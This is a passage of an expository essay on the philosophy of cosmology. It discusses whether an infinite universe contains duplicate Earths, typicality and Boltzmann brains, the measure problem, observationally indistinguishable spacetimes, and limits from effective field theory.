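In *Many worlds in one* (2001), Garriga and Vilenkin argued that the region we can see has exact duplicates. Their argument requires such a region to have a finite number of possible histories, which classical physics does not ensure. Quantum uncertainty means that nobody could distinguish positions that are too close together, even in principle. Without this limit, moving a chair by one centimetre, half a centimetre, a quarter and so on would seem to give infinitely many possible states, to use an example from *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011).

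To count the histories, Garriga and Vilenkin divide the region's space and time into $N_c$ small cells and the possible contents of each cell into $N_b$ bins. A history assigns one bin to each cell, so there are $N_b^{N_c}$ histories. They get an upper limit of roughly $e^{10^{244}}$ using the smallest cells that make sense, and the 244 falls below 150 if the cells are the size of an atom.

The claim that there are infinitely many regions rests on inflation, the theory that a burst of extremely fast expansion preceded the hot early universe. An unstable form of vacuum drives the expansion, and in most versions of the theory this vacuum grows faster than it decays, so inflation always continues somewhere. Where inflation ends, it leaves a bubble of ordinary space. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, explain that each bubble is infinite by its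 internal measure of time, even if the whole universe is finite by some other measure. They conclude that every possible history occurs infinitely often "with probability 1". They accept that an infinite universe could contain only finitely many copies of a given history, just as a coin tossed forever could always land tails, but they set this possibility aside because its probability is zero.

Tegmark (2003), in *Parallel Universes*, estimates how far away the duplicates are. A region the size of our observable universe, if it is not too hot, has room for about $10^{115}$ protons. Each proton position is either full or empty, which gives $2^{10^{115}}$ arrangements, so the distance to the nearest match, in region-widths, should be about the cube root of that number. Tegmark puts this at roughly $10^{10^{115}}$ metres. Taking the cube root and converting to powers of ten reduce the exponent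 $10^{115}$ by a factor of about ten, which is negligible at this level of precision. The nearest copy of a particular reader would be about $10^{10^{29}}$ metres away, and probably much closer, because the processes by which planets form and life evolves operate everywhere.

Garriga and Vilenkin exclude every history that breaks an exact conservation law, so the probability $p$ that a machine creates energy is exactly zero, and the expected number of such machines is zero however many regions there are. The warm-water machine has a tiny but nonzero chance of lifting its apple, so in an infinite universe it does so somewhere. Every other arrangement of matter that is merely improbable also occurs somewhere, including a mile-wide gold sphere. We can still reasonably be almost certain that no such arrangement exists in any one galaxy, but the same denial is false of the universe as a whole.

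### What the argument assumes

The argument needs several premises:

| Premise | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Space is infinite and has matter throughout | The number of regions is finite, and $p$ may be too small for them |
| The regions are independent | A single fact may settle the outcome in all of them |
| The regions start in similar conditions | The chance may shrink with distance, or be zero |
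| The event has a positive chance | Even infinitely many attempts may fail |

Garriga and Vilenkin expect distant regions to be statistically independent, although neighbouring ones share some large-scale features. Tegmark relies on inflation to set the starting conditions by producing random ripples in the density of matter, with the same statistics everywhere. Astronomers have good evidence that the universe is uniform as far as they can see, but it is less clear whether anyone could ever establish that space is infinite.

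Exact duplicates also require a finite number of distinguishable states, but life and very close copies of the Earth don't. If infinitely many darts are thrown independently at a dartboard, then with probability 1 none hits the exact centre, but infinitely many land within a millimetre of it, and infinitely many within a millionth of a millimetre.

This weakens one of Soler Gil and Alfonseca's main objections. They correctly point out that in classical physics the possible histories form a larger infinity than the planets do, so every planet could have its own history. This blocks the inference to exact copies, but the histories could still be very similar, just as darts could all land at different points and still cluster around the centre.

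Soler Gil and Alfonseca also argue that close copies have probability zero. They reason that the histories close to ours fill a finite volume in an infinite space of possibilities, and a finite number divided by an infinite one is zero. This assumes that equal volumes are equally probable, which is impossible if the total volume is infinite, because the probabilities could not add up to 1. A bell curve also extends to infinity, but it gives every finite interval a positive probability.

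Another objection is that similar histories drift apart, because the equations are chaotic and quantum uncertainty prevents two regions from starting exactly alike. Most pairs surely would, which makes $p$ much smaller but doesn't show that it is zero.

Soler Gil and Alfonseca's criticism of the 2001 argument is stronger. Garriga and Vilenkin acknowledge that gravity allows matter to reach unlimited density, as in black holes, and they put all the extreme cases into one bin because such conditions are remote from human life. Soler Gil and Alfonseca reply that every region went through extreme conditions at the Big Bang, and that the number of bins might keep growing as space expands. They also note that nobody has found evidence that space has a quantum structure. Exact duplication requires all of these premises, and each adds some doubt. Garriga and Vilenkin called their argument "far from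 being a rigorous proof", but in a popular book published in 2006, Vilenkin called the same conclusion inevitable.

### An unknown that every region shares

So far the calculation has taken the premises for granted. Suppose there is a probability $u$ that something we do not know about makes $p$ zero in every region except ours. All the matter might belong to a finite island with endless empty space around it, for example, or life might depend on a field that exists only here. With $N$ other regions, the probability that the event happens in at least one of them is

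$$P = (1-u)\left[1-(1-p)^N\right].$$

As $N$ grows, this tends to $1-u$ and never exceeds it. If $u$ is 1%, the probability is 99% with $10^{102}$ regions, and it is still 99% with infinitely many.

The Borel–Cantelli lemma doesn't help, because the regions are independent only if we already know whether the shared unknown exists. In a simpler case, somebody tosses one coin and every region displays the result. Each region has a 50% chance of showing heads, and these chances add up to infinity, but the probability that at least one region shows heads is still 50%.

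For the claim about the machine, $1-u$ was only a lower limit on the probability. Here the claim is false whenever the unknown exists, so its probability is at most $1-u$. If someone is only 90% sure that space is infinite, and the other premises have a 99% chance of holding in an infinite universe, the argument guarantees a probability of only about 89% ($0.9 \times 0.99$).

However, many kinds of ignorance stop mattering in an infinite universe. If undiscovered chemistry made life so rare that $p$ was $10^{-200}$ instead of $10^{-100}$, a universe of $10^{102}$ regions would probably contain no other life, but an infinite universe would still contain infinitely many inhabited planets. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether space is infinite and whether distant regions are like ours.

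Soler Gil and Alfonseca report that Ellis and Brundrit conceded in an endnote that the one instance of life we have seen doesn't settle whether $p$ is positive, and add that finding life on a finite number of other planets wouldn't settle it either. Logically, they are right, because events with probability zero can happen, as when a dart lands at a particular point on a board. But a theory on which life has probability zero assigns probability zero to what we observe, so by Bayes' rule our evidence favours almost any theory on which life has a positive chance. Life is also a broad category, so its appearance is more like a dart landing within a millimetre of the centre, which has positive probability, than like one hitting the exact centre.

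Our existence does not reduce $u$, though. Life on Earth may be exactly as probable if life can arise only here as it is if life can arise everywhere. As with the law that fails only where nobody has looked, the case against the "only here" hypothesis has to rest mainly on its low prior probability.

Monton (2004) argues in *Life is Evidence for an Infinite Universe* that life's existence is evidence that space is infinite, because life seems improbable in a finite universe but should be expected in an infinite one. If a finite universe had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing life, this reasoning would multiply the odds that space is infinite by 1,000. That holds if the evidence is "there is life somewhere". But if the evidence is "there is life in this region", its probability is $p$ however many other regions exist, and the odds don't change.

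### Whether only certain data may test a theory

Cosmologists disagree about which of those descriptions of the evidence to use. Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, imagine a universe that goes through many cycles, each of them either red or blue. Each cycle has a chance $p_E$ of containing an observer. On one theory all the cycles are red, and on another only some are. We look around and see red. Hartle and Srednicki say that all we have learned is that at least one red cycle contains an observer, and if there are $N_R$ red cycles the probability of that is

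$$1-(1-p_E)^{N_R}.$$

The formula for independent regions also applies here. If both theories predict infinitely many red cycles, both assign probability 1 to the observation. The observation therefore cannot favour either theory, even if only one cycle in a million is red under the second.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, call this the Principle of Required Certainty: only what we know for certain from a measurement, that the data exist at least once, may count when we evaluate a theory. They reject it, and use a textbook problem to show why. One urn contains 2 white balls and 8 black ones, and another contains 8 white and 2 black. Somebody picks an urn at random and draws a white ball. The probability that it came from the first urn is

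$$\frac{\frac12 \times \frac{2}{10}}{\frac12 \times \frac{2}{10} + \frac12 \times \frac{8}{10}} = \frac15.$$

But we know for certain only that this urn contained at least one white ball. We already knew that about both urns, so under the principle the probability would stay at 1/2. Azhar and colleagues add that a physicist who counts radioactive decays learns for certain only that the decay rate is not zero. Any other conclusion about the rate is probabilistic.

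The principle would also undermine the case for universal laws. Suppose energy conservation is false and each test of it has an even chance of failing. The probability that a given laboratory would see a million successes in a row is about 1 in $10^{301{,}030}$, but with infinitely many laboratories, some would see it with probability 1. If our evidence were only that somebody somewhere has seen a million successes, it would be equally probable whether the law is true or false, and under Wrinch and Jeffreys's formula a sceptic who gave the law a 1% chance would stay at 1%. *Anthropics in infinite universes* makes a similar point about gravity, which would seem to exist somewhere by chance even if it did not exist. Anyone who believes that everything possible happens somewhere is relying on physics, so they can't consistently accept a rule under which an infinite universe makes the evidence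 for physics worthless.

Hartle and Srednicki's position rests on a serious objection to calculating as if some process had picked us at random from all observers, when nobody knows of any such process. In their example, one theory predicts a huge population of intelligent beings in the atmosphere of Jupiter and another predicts none. If we reason as though we could equally well have been any intelligent being in the solar system, the fact that we are human counts heavily against the first theory before anyone has looked at Jupiter, which they call absurd.

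Srednicki and Hartle's later work is also subtler than the name "Required Certainty" suggests. In *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009), they agree that the existence of "at least one instance of our data" is useless for choosing between theories of a very large universe. They propose testing each theory together with an explicit assumption about which of the many copies of our data is likely to be ours. If we are equally likely to be any observer, then seeing red does favour the theory on which every cycle is red. They can therefore get the textbook answer, but they want the assumption behind it tested against others.

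Azhar and colleagues reply that this leaves too much freedom. The background radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In a large enough universe, somebody will measure 5 degrees instead, and a theorist could "predict" 5 degrees by assuming that we are that observer. Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, objects to an earlier step, the way Hartle and Srednicki assign probabilities to observations. The probabilities a theory gives to all possible observations should add up to 1. In the universe with red and blue cycles, "somebody sees red" and "somebody sees blue" can each have probability 1, so they add up to 2.

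### Typical observers

Assuming typicality means reasoning as if we were a random member of some group. Azhar and colleagues borrow an example from Vilenkin, in which everyone at a conference wears a hat they cannot see, and 80% of the hats are white. If everyone bets that their own hat is white, 80% of them win. If they decide they have no idea and bet at random, only about half win. White is the better bet even if the hats were not handed out at random.

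Choosing the group is harder. Azhar and colleagues point out that if we assumed we were typical of life on Earth, we would expect to be single-celled organisms. They therefore assume typicality only among observers with exactly the same beliefs and memories. We already know that we are not Jovians, so under this assumption our being human is no evidence against them. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) describes a similar solution.

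*Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007) offers another solution, which keeps the wider group but weights each theory's prior probability by the number of observers it predicts. If there are 1,000 Jovians for every human, the theory with Jovians gains a factor of 1,001 at the start and loses the same factor when we find that we are human. The correction works here but is controversial, because any theory could gain a high probability just by predicting an enormous population.

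*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) disputes the claim that no data support our typicality, because anyone can compare their details with those of the world's population and find that they are fairly ordinary. This shows that most people are typical humans, but it is much weaker evidence that humans are typical of observers elsewhere, since it includes no data about those observers.

### Boltzmann brains

Unlimited time can produce improbable things, just as unlimited space can. If dark energy keeps a constant density for ever, the universe will end up almost empty, but Azhar and colleagues explain that it will keep a temperature $T$ of about $2 \times 10^{-34}$ electronvolts, in units of energy. Random fluctuations at that temperature can produce any object, with a probability of roughly $e^{-E/T}$ for an object of energy $E$. For a one-kilogram brain, the probability is about 1 in $10^{10^{69}}$.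 Such a brain, which physicists call a Boltzmann brain, could have false memories identical to all those of a particular living person.

Stars burn out after a finite time, but the fluctuations continue forever. Boltzmann brains with a given person's memories would therefore eventually vastly outnumber the people who acquired those memories by living. If we are typical of observers with our memories, we are almost certainly Boltzmann brains, and we should expect our surroundings to dissolve in the next moment.

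They don't dissolve, but that may not be a refutation, because a brain that had only just formed might seem to remember that they hadn't. Such a brain would also have no reason to trust its physics, including the theory that led it to expect Boltzmann brains. The physicist Sean Carroll, quoted by Azhar and colleagues, calls such theories "cognitively unstable", because "they cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed." Azhar and colleagues agree and reject these theories as useless for science, though they don't claim to have shown them false. Srednicki and Hartle would keep the theory and assume instead that we live soon after a big bang, when ordinary observers are in the majority.

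Whichever answer is right, the difficulty comes from endless time, not endless space. At the present age of the universe, regions like ours should contain far more ordinary observers than Boltzmann brains, however many regions there are. If dark energy is weakening, as recent surveys suggest, the endless empty phase might never come.

### Fractions of an infinite set

To reason from typicality, we need to know what fraction of observers see a given thing, but an infinite set may have no definite fractions. *Eternal Inflation* (Norton, 2018) quotes an illustration by Alan Guth, the physicist who proposed inflation. The fraction of whole numbers that are odd tends to one half if we list them in the usual order, but to two thirds if we list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one. Every number still appears exactly once. The measure problem is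 cosmologists' name for this lack of a correct way to count.

Knobe and colleagues count the planets within a sphere inside a single uniform bubble and let the sphere grow. The fraction with life approaches the same value wherever the sphere is centred. No method of this kind works as well for all the bubbles together. One obvious method is to count everything up to a certain time and then let that time increase. But new bubbles form at an accelerating rate, so young ones always dominate the count, and this method makes a universe as old as ours seem extremely unlikely compared with one only slightly younger. Azhar and colleagues set the measure problem aside, and their arguments apply directly only to universes that are very large but finite.

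Norton suspects that probability is the wrong tool here. If we have no reason to favour any bubble, renumbering the bubbles should not change our judgements. Suppose infinitely many bubbles have a density within 10% of a certain value and infinitely many don't, and the same is true for 20%. Some renumbering turns the 10% group into the 20% group, so Norton gives both the same chance, even though the 20% group includes every bubble in the 10% group and more. An ordinary probability could do this only if the extra bubbles had probability zero. Norton concludes that we can still reason about the bubbles, but too weakly to test eternal inflation.

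Claims about "at least one" region are much less vulnerable to this problem than claims about "most" regions. If every coin in an infinite array has a physical chance of 1/2 of landing heads, then infinitely many land heads with probability 1, whatever order we count them in. The Borel–Cantelli argument uses the chance of the event in each region and doesn't require the fraction of all regions where it occurs.

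That chance needs a physical basis, however. Norton holds that probabilities apply only where the physical facts support them, and he quotes Stefan Hollands and Robert Wald's criticism of cosmologists who reason as if a blindfolded Creator had thrown a dart at a board of possible universes. If no random process set the starting conditions in distant regions, $p$ may have no value there. Quantum fluctuations during inflation would supply such a process. Ellis and Brundrit had nothing comparable and had to assume that the probability was positive, so the modern argument improves on theirs only to the extent that inflation is well founded.

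### Laws that vary between bubbles

In some theories of inflation, the laws that physicists measure also vary from bubble to bubble. Tegmark explains that the same fundamental equations can have several stable or nearly stable solutions, somewhat as water can be liquid or ice. Bubbles that settle into different solutions could have different constants, particles or even numbers of large dimensions. For example, some bubbles might have two families of quarks, while ours has three. Physicists call these local rules effective laws.

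These theories make the argument from humility more specific. Rules that hold everywhere we can look might be local results of deeper laws and past events, like Hume's Scottish calendar. The chance of life could then be zero in many or even all other bubbles. But if our own bubble is infinite and has the same effective laws throughout, it still contains infinitely many inhabited planets, whatever the other bubbles are like.

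The variation would not make the perpetual motion machine likely either. Garriga and Vilenkin treat exact conservation laws as limits on every history, and a bubble with heavier electrons or an extra family of quarks can still conserve energy locally. If our bubble is infinite, a galaxy 100 billion light years away is inside it. The other bubbles are out of reach in a stronger sense. Tegmark describes them as more than infinitely far away, because the space in between keeps inflating faster than anything could cross it.

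## What general relativity says observers cannot determine

Life elsewhere and duplicate Earths are nearly certain only if space is infinite and distant regions are like ours. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, limits how far observation can establish either condition. Several theorems show that even observers with perfect instruments and perfect knowledge of the laws of physics could not deduce the overall structure of the universe from what they saw.

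### Two universes that look the same

A spacetime is a model of a whole universe. It includes every event, past, present and future, and a geometry that determines the distances and times between events and which events can affect which. General relativity allows a huge number of spacetimes, just as Newton's laws allow a huge number of solar systems. An observer's past, at a given moment, is the set of events from which something slower than light could have reached the observer by then. (Leaving out light itself makes the mathematics easier and changes nothing important.)

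Norton offers a loose analogy in which an ant can see only the surrounding 10,000 square feet of an enormous sheet of paper. The sheet might be flat and endless, or it might be rolled into a cylinder a mile around. Rolling paper doesn't stretch it, so every length and angle in the ant's patch is the same in both cases.

The ant could discover that it was on a cylinder by leaving a mark and walking round to it. But Malament, in *Observationally Indistinguishable Space-times*, describes two universes that not even someone who lived for ever could tell apart. Both have a single dimension of space, with position $x$, and at time $t$ every distance is $\cosh t = (e^t + e^{-t})/2$ times its smallest value. Space therefore shrinks until $t = 0$ and then expands faster and faster. Light takes a time $dt = \cosh t\,dx$ to cross a stretch $dx$, so over the whole of time a ray covers only

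$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{dt}{\cosh t} = \pi.$$

An immortal observer therefore sees up to a distance $\pi$ on either side, a strip $2\pi$ wide. Space is an endless line in one universe and a circle in the other. Malament makes the circular universe by cutting out a strip $2\pi$ wide and joining its edges. The observer's strip fits around the circle without overlapping itself, so nobody there ever sees the same object in two directions.

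Something similar could be true of our universe. On Ord's figures, which assume constant dark energy, observers who stay on Earth will never see anything now more than 62.9 billion light years away. Suppose space repeats every 130 billion light years, like a room in which anyone who walks out through one wall comes back in through the opposite one. Everything people on Earth could ever see would fit into that space without duplication. The galaxy 100 billion light years away could then also be 30 billion light years away in the opposite direction, where a telescope might already pick up its old light. Whether that galaxy is beyond observation therefore depends on the overall shape of space.

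If space repeated every 60 billion light years, astronomers might recognize the same region in two directions. They could detect a small enough finite universe this way, but no observation could show that space never repeats.

### What Glymour, Malament and Manchak established

Malament developed an idea from the philosopher Clark Glymour. In Glymour's version, two spacetimes are observationally indistinguishable if everything any observer could see in one, even over an endless life, has an exact counterpart in the other, and vice versa. Glymour found such pairs among uniform universes in which horizons limit what everyone can see. Some spacetimes belong to no such pair. One is the flat spacetime of special relativity, where someone who lived for ever would eventually see everything.

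Malament also proposed a weaker definition, which concerns what an observer could know at some particular moment. Write $I^-(p)$ for the past of an observer at the event $p$. A spacetime $M$ is observationally indistinguishable from $M'$ in this sense if

$$\text{for every } p \text{ in } M \text{ there is a } p' \text{ in } M' \text{ such that } I^-(p) \text{ and } I^-(p') \text{ have the same geometry.}$$

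This relation can hold in only one direction. Suppose one universe consists entirely of regions of type A, another contains both A and B regions, and horizons stop anyone from seeing much more than one region. Nobody in the first universe can rule out being in the second, but someone in the second who sees a B region knows they are not in the first.

Manchak (2009), in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?*, proved that nearly every spacetime is observationally indistinguishable from another one with a different overall structure. Malament had sketched an argument for this in 1977. The second spacetime also satisfies every local condition that the first does. A local condition, such as Einstein's equation for gravity, depends only on what happens in the immediate neighbourhood of each event. The theorem applies to any spacetime in which no single observer's past includes everything.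 The exceptions contain paths through time that lead back to where they started.

Manchak builds the second spacetime out of copies of the first:

1. Choose a list of observers whose pasts, taken together, cover the whole original spacetime, and make a copy of the spacetime for each observer on the list.
2. In the first copy, pick a small region of space at one instant, outside the first observer's past, and cut a slit there. Such a region must exist, because no observer's past includes everything.
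3. Cut a matching slit in a spare copy and join the edges crosswise, so that whatever enters the slit in one copy comes out in the other.
4. Link the spare copy in the same way to the second observer's copy, through a slit outside that observer's past, and continue down the list without end.

The result is an endless chain of universes, joined by what amount to wormholes. Each observer's past is intact in one of the copies, because all the slits in that copy lie outside that past. Every small neighbourhood in the chain matches one in the original, so the same local laws hold throughout.

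*On Under-determination in Cosmology* (Butterfield, 2014) describes how Manchak later strengthened the result by showing that the partner can also lack four global properties that the original has. One of these is isotropy, which means being alike in every direction from every point, so nobody could deduce from observations that the whole universe is isotropic. Malament had already argued that the method can copy matter as well as geometry, so looking at stars or background radiation would not help.

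Because local energy conservation is also a local condition, it holds throughout the chain if it holds throughout the original spacetime, and a perpetual motion machine is then impossible in both. The theorem therefore does not make the impossibility of such a machine any less certain than the law itself. But someone who knew the law for certain still could not deduce whether space is infinite or whether matter is spread evenly through it.

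The theorem also gives no support to the law. Manchak assumes that the laws we find locally apply everywhere, and calls this assumption unverifiable. Malament's looser construction joins the observers' pasts with "filler" that has to be smooth but is otherwise almost arbitrary, so the filler could contain matter that breaks the known laws, and no observer whose past the construction copies would notice.

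### Whether the alternatives are realistic

Nobody thinks that we live in an endless chain of spliced universes. *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016) says that one possible response is to dismiss some of the alternatives as unphysical, and that cosmologists' current disputes about what data can settle concern other questions. *Observations and predictions from past lightcones* (2021) instead asks which extra conditions would guarantee that observationally indistinguishable spacetimes are the same.

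It is hard to find a law that excludes all the alternatives. Linford (2026), in *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe*, starts with a standard expanding universe in which every path, traced backwards, ends at a Big Bang. Linford joins copies of this universe into a chain, replacing one copy with another solution of Einstein's equation, in which a ball of matter bursts out of a white hole (a black hole run backwards in time) into empty space. Some paths through the empty space extend back forever, so the chain has no common beginning. The chain still satisfies Einstein's equation, its matter has positive energy, and energy is conserved locally.

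Linford agrees that any particular chain is implausible, but points out that there are many other ways to construct a partner, so the chance that some partner is the true spacetime could be much higher than the chance that any given one is. For the same reason, an exception to a law is more probable in some galaxy or other than in a named galaxy. But this shows only that the total probability might not be small. To calculate it, we would need probabilities for whole spacetimes, which general relativity does not supply.

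### What induction can add

Norton argues that the theorems only prevent us from deducing which spacetime we live in. Our observations are logically compatible with many spacetimes, but they are also compatible with gravity failing tomorrow, which we reject by induction. Induction also seems to give us good reason not to expect a wormhole to a duplicate universe, since nobody has ever seen one.

Norton's difficulty is explaining why such inferences are good. Quantum theory gives us a reason to expect a radioactive atom to decay within ten half-lives, because it puts the probability at $1 - (1/2)^{10}$, or about 99.9%. General relativity specifies which spacetimes are possible but assigns them no probabilities.

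Observers in a flat spacetime that stops at some moment have exactly the same pasts as observers in one that continues for ever. All of them have found that time continued whenever they waited another millisecond. Observers in a universe that is going to collapse have the same unbroken record, yet general relativity implies that time will end for them. This record is therefore not enough to justify the natural inference that time will always continue, which also depends on what else is true of the universe.

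Physicists usually assume that spacetime is as large as it can be, which excludes spacetimes that stop for no reason. Norton traces this assumption to the principle of plenitude, the old idea that nature makes everything it can. People appeal instead to simplicity to exclude needless duplicates of our region. But plenitude would favour the duplicates, so someone who uses both principles needs a reason for switching between them.

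Simplicity counts against Manchak's chain, which requires an arbitrary choice of slit at every link. It is less helpful in deciding between an endless space and one that repeats, because each is simpler in a different way. The endless space needs no rule for joining its edges, while the repeating one contains far fewer galaxies.

McCoy (2015) argues in *Prediction in General Relativity* that the sceptics set too high a standard. Evidence can favour one of two spacetimes even if it is compatible with both. No observer has complete data even about their own past, because light scatters on its way to them, so astronomers always have to fill gaps by inference. McCoy adds that we extend Einstein's equation to unseen places by the same induction we use to extend the even distribution of matter, so people who accept the first extension have no good reason to reject the second.

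McCoy is right that both are inductions, but they need not be equally strong. The philosopher Claus Beisbart, whom McCoy quotes, suggests that induction may be safer for laws than for initial conditions, because people often suppose that laws hold necessarily and initial conditions could have been otherwise. McCoy does not find that intuition decisive. A less metaphysical reason for the difference is that matter is visibly uneven on small scales and looks even only when astronomers average it over very large ones, whereas nobody has found a scale on which local energy conservation fails.

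### The cosmological principle

The cosmological principle would remove most of the uncertainty, if we had good reason to believe it of the whole universe. Butterfield explains that it reduces the geometry of spacetime to one of three kinds of spatial curvature and a single function for how the size of the universe changes over time. (It would still leave open whether space is endless, since both of Malament's universes are perfectly uniform.)

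The evidence for the cosmological principle is good within the observable universe. Galaxies form clusters and clusters form superclusters, so astronomers have to average over regions about 300 million light years across. The observable universe contains thousands of regions that size, and several independent kinds of observation suggest that they are much alike. Butterfield thinks it is very hard to justify extending the principle to the rest of the universe, because the region we can see may be a tiny fraction of the whole.

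A small sample can be adequate if it is random. A poll of 1,000 people can represent a country of 100 million, but not if they all live on the same street. Our sample of the universe is like a poll of one street, because all of it lies around one point.

Cosmologists used to accept the principle as a reasonable starting point. In a passage that Linford quotes, George Ellis, Roy Maartens and Malcolm MacCallum write that exactly uniform universes have zero probability among all possible ones "on any reasonable measure", and that from the late 1970s it became common to assume that the universe is not special in this way. Approximate uniformity could still be fairly likely, like a dart landing near the exact centre of a board, but cosmologists still have to explain it.

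Inflation is the best-known explanation for the uniformity of the region we see. If it stretched one small patch to a size far larger than that region, the region should look nearly uniform. But Butterfield, following Beisbart, points out that the same theory implies that extremely distant regions are typically not like ours, which suggests that the uniformity ends somewhere.

The uniform region around us probably doesn't end just outside our view, because inflation would have had to last almost exactly the right length of time for that to happen. Linford cites a 2026 review that makes a similar point about a space that repeats, which would have visible effects only if inflation did not last too long. If inflation happened, a galaxy 100 billion light years away is probably in surroundings much like ours. This argument gives little support to the same claim about a region $10^{100}$ light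 years away, and some arguments for duplicate Earths need regions much farther away than that.

### The Copernican principle

Cosmologists often support the cosmological principle with the Copernican principle that we do not occupy a special place. The cosmic background radiation is almost the same in every direction from Earth. That alone doesn't show that the universe is uniform, because a universe arranged in concentric shells around us would also look the same in every direction. But J. Ehlers, P. Geren and R. K. Sachs proved in a 1968 paper that an expanding universe of radiation and pressureless matter is uniform if the radiation is the same in every direction from every point. We observe it from only one point, so cosmologists use the Copernican principle to argue that it is also the same in every direction from the others.

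Linford argues that the principle is either false or useless for this purpose. If it means that whatever is true near one point is true near every other, it is false, since the inside of a star differs from the space between galaxies. If it means only that the laws do not single out any place, Linford's chain satisfies it as well as the standard universe does.

An intermediate version says that we are probably in a typical place. This has some force against the concentric shells, because if the universe would look as even as it does to us only from within the central 1% of the shells' radius, just one place in a million would have such a view. Butterfield replies that our position may be untypical because of a selection effect. According to Linford, C. B. Collins and Stephen Hawking argued in 1973 that galaxies and life can form only in universes that expand at nearly the same rate in every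 direction. If so, observers would always find themselves in such a universe, however rare it was.

Being in a typical place would tell us little about what lies far beyond the horizon. A sailor in the middle of the Pacific sees water in every direction, as would someone at almost any other point in the ocean. The sailor can reasonably expect more water just over the horizon, but would be wrong to conclude that the Earth has no land. John Earman objects that the Copernican principle sounds modest but supports immodest conclusions, and the sailor would be drawing one by going from "I am nowhere special" to a claim about the whole planet.

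### Astronomers who arrive too late

Good observations and correct laws can also lead people to a false picture of the universe. In *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology*, Krauss and Scherrer (2007) work out what astronomers in our galaxy would see in the far future if dark energy keeps a constant density. Gravity will hold together the Milky Way, Andromeda and their small neighbours, which will merge into a single galaxy. Everything else will cross the event horizon within roughly 100 billion years, and its remaining light will eventually become too faint and stretched to detect.

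The other evidence for the Big Bang will disappear too. In some 320 billion years, distances will have grown by a factor of about 100 million, and the wavelength of the background radiation will be hundreds of kilometres. The thin gas between the stars blocks waves that long, so no instrument inside the galaxy could detect them. Today about a quarter of ordinary matter by mass is helium from the early universe. Stars will eventually raise the proportion of helium to about 60% and destroy most of the deuterium, which will hide the original amounts.

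These astronomers would not discover their mistake by applying general relativity. Under the theory, a universe evenly filled with ordinary matter must expand or contract, but a lone galaxy in empty space can last for a long time, and they would see only a lone galaxy. They could work out from the ages of stars and the amount of helium that their galaxy had not always existed. Krauss and Scherrer expect them to conclude that it is a single island in a static, empty universe, the standard view in about 1900.

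A star thrown out of the galaxy would speed up as it moved away, and observers who followed it far enough could still detect the expansion. Without that evidence, they would reasonably conclude that they lived in an island universe, and they would be wrong about nearly everything that exists.

Their mistake would be mostly about boundary conditions, but they would also miss dark energy, whose density by then would be about a trillion times the average density of matter within their horizon. It would be everywhere, including in their laboratories, but too weak to notice on the scale of a galaxy. The argument from humility is about unknown mechanisms of this kind, which control the universe at large but which local observers cannot detect. Even so, dark energy would not run a perpetual motion machine, so astronomers who wrongly said that there are no other galaxies would still be right to say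 that no machine anywhere creates energy.

We may have missed evidence in the same way. Krauss and Scherrer note that when the universe was a tenth of its present age, nobody could have detected the effect of dark energy on its expansion. Inflation, if it happened, would have carried most traces of what came before it too far away for us to see. But if dark energy is weakening, as recent surveys suggest, future astronomers may be able to see more than Krauss and Scherrer expected.

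In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, Bamonti (2024) asks what happens to knowledge once the evidence has gone. Bamonti dates the loss to about 61.6 billion years from now, when the density of matter will be a hundred-thousandth that of dark energy. That seems too early, because a galaxy now 60 million light years away would then be only about 2 billion light years away, well inside the event horizon. Krauss and Scherrer's estimate of 100 billion years looks more realistic.

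The philosopher Alexander Bird holds that science progresses by accumulating knowledge, which must be both true and well supported by evidence. Bamonti argues that once nobody can make new observations, whenever that happens, even old knowledge may become mere belief, because people can no longer check it when doubts arise.

Suppose that the future astronomers inherit our records of other galaxies. If the records are genuine, they support an expanding universe as strongly as they do today. But the astronomers would see an empty sky through their own telescopes, and might suspect that the records were a legend or a hoax. If they gave the records a 60% chance of being genuine, and thought an expanding universe only 5% likely otherwise, their confidence in it would be about 62% ($0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.05$). Even with the same data as ours, they might be only slightly more confident in expansion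 than in the archive. They could confirm conservation of energy without the archive by repeating the experiments themselves.

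## Limits that particle physics and laboratory experiments set on unknown forces

Particle physics limits what undiscovered fields can do to ordinary matter, often without anyone having to know what the fields are. We may be overlooking such fields all around us now, as Krauss and Scherrer's future astronomers would overlook dark energy. The limits therefore bear on the argument from humility that one of these fields might matter in a place nobody can see. Much of the reasoning behind the limits comes from effective field theories, which are accurate below a stated energy, whatever happens above it.

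### How an effective field theory works

In quantum field theory, particles are excitations of fields that fill all of space. The higher a particle's energy, the shorter its wavelength and the finer the detail it can reveal, so physicists treat "high energy" and "short distance" as nearly the same thing. A photon of orange light has an energy of about 2 electronvolts and a wavelength of about 600 nanometres. A particle with an energy of $10^{11}$ electronvolts has a wavelength of about $10^{-17}$ metres, less than a hundredth of the width of a proton.

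McKenzie (2024), in *No grounds for effective theories*, explains why unknown physics at high energies might seem to make every low-energy prediction unreliable. Fields interact at points, and under the uncertainty principle a process in a tiny region involves a huge range of momenta. To predict what happens when two slow electrons meet, physicists therefore have to add up contributions from processes of every energy, and the total is usually infinite. They learned to remove the infinities by adjusting the constants in the theory, a procedure called renormalization, which Richard Feynman described as "sweeping infinities under the rug". The predictions were extremely accurate, but it was unclear why adjusting a few constants could absorb the effects of everything that happens at high energies.

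The physicist Kenneth Wilson found the explanation in the early 1970s. In outline, his method has four steps:

1. Choose a cutoff, an energy $\Lambda$ well above the energies of interest.
2. Split each field into a part with energies above $\Lambda$ and a part with energies below it.
3. Average over everything the high-energy part could be doing.
4. Write down the theory that results for the low-energy part alone.

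The result has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_\Lambda = \mathcal{L}_0 + \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} g_n\left(\frac{E}{\Lambda}\right)^n O_n.$$

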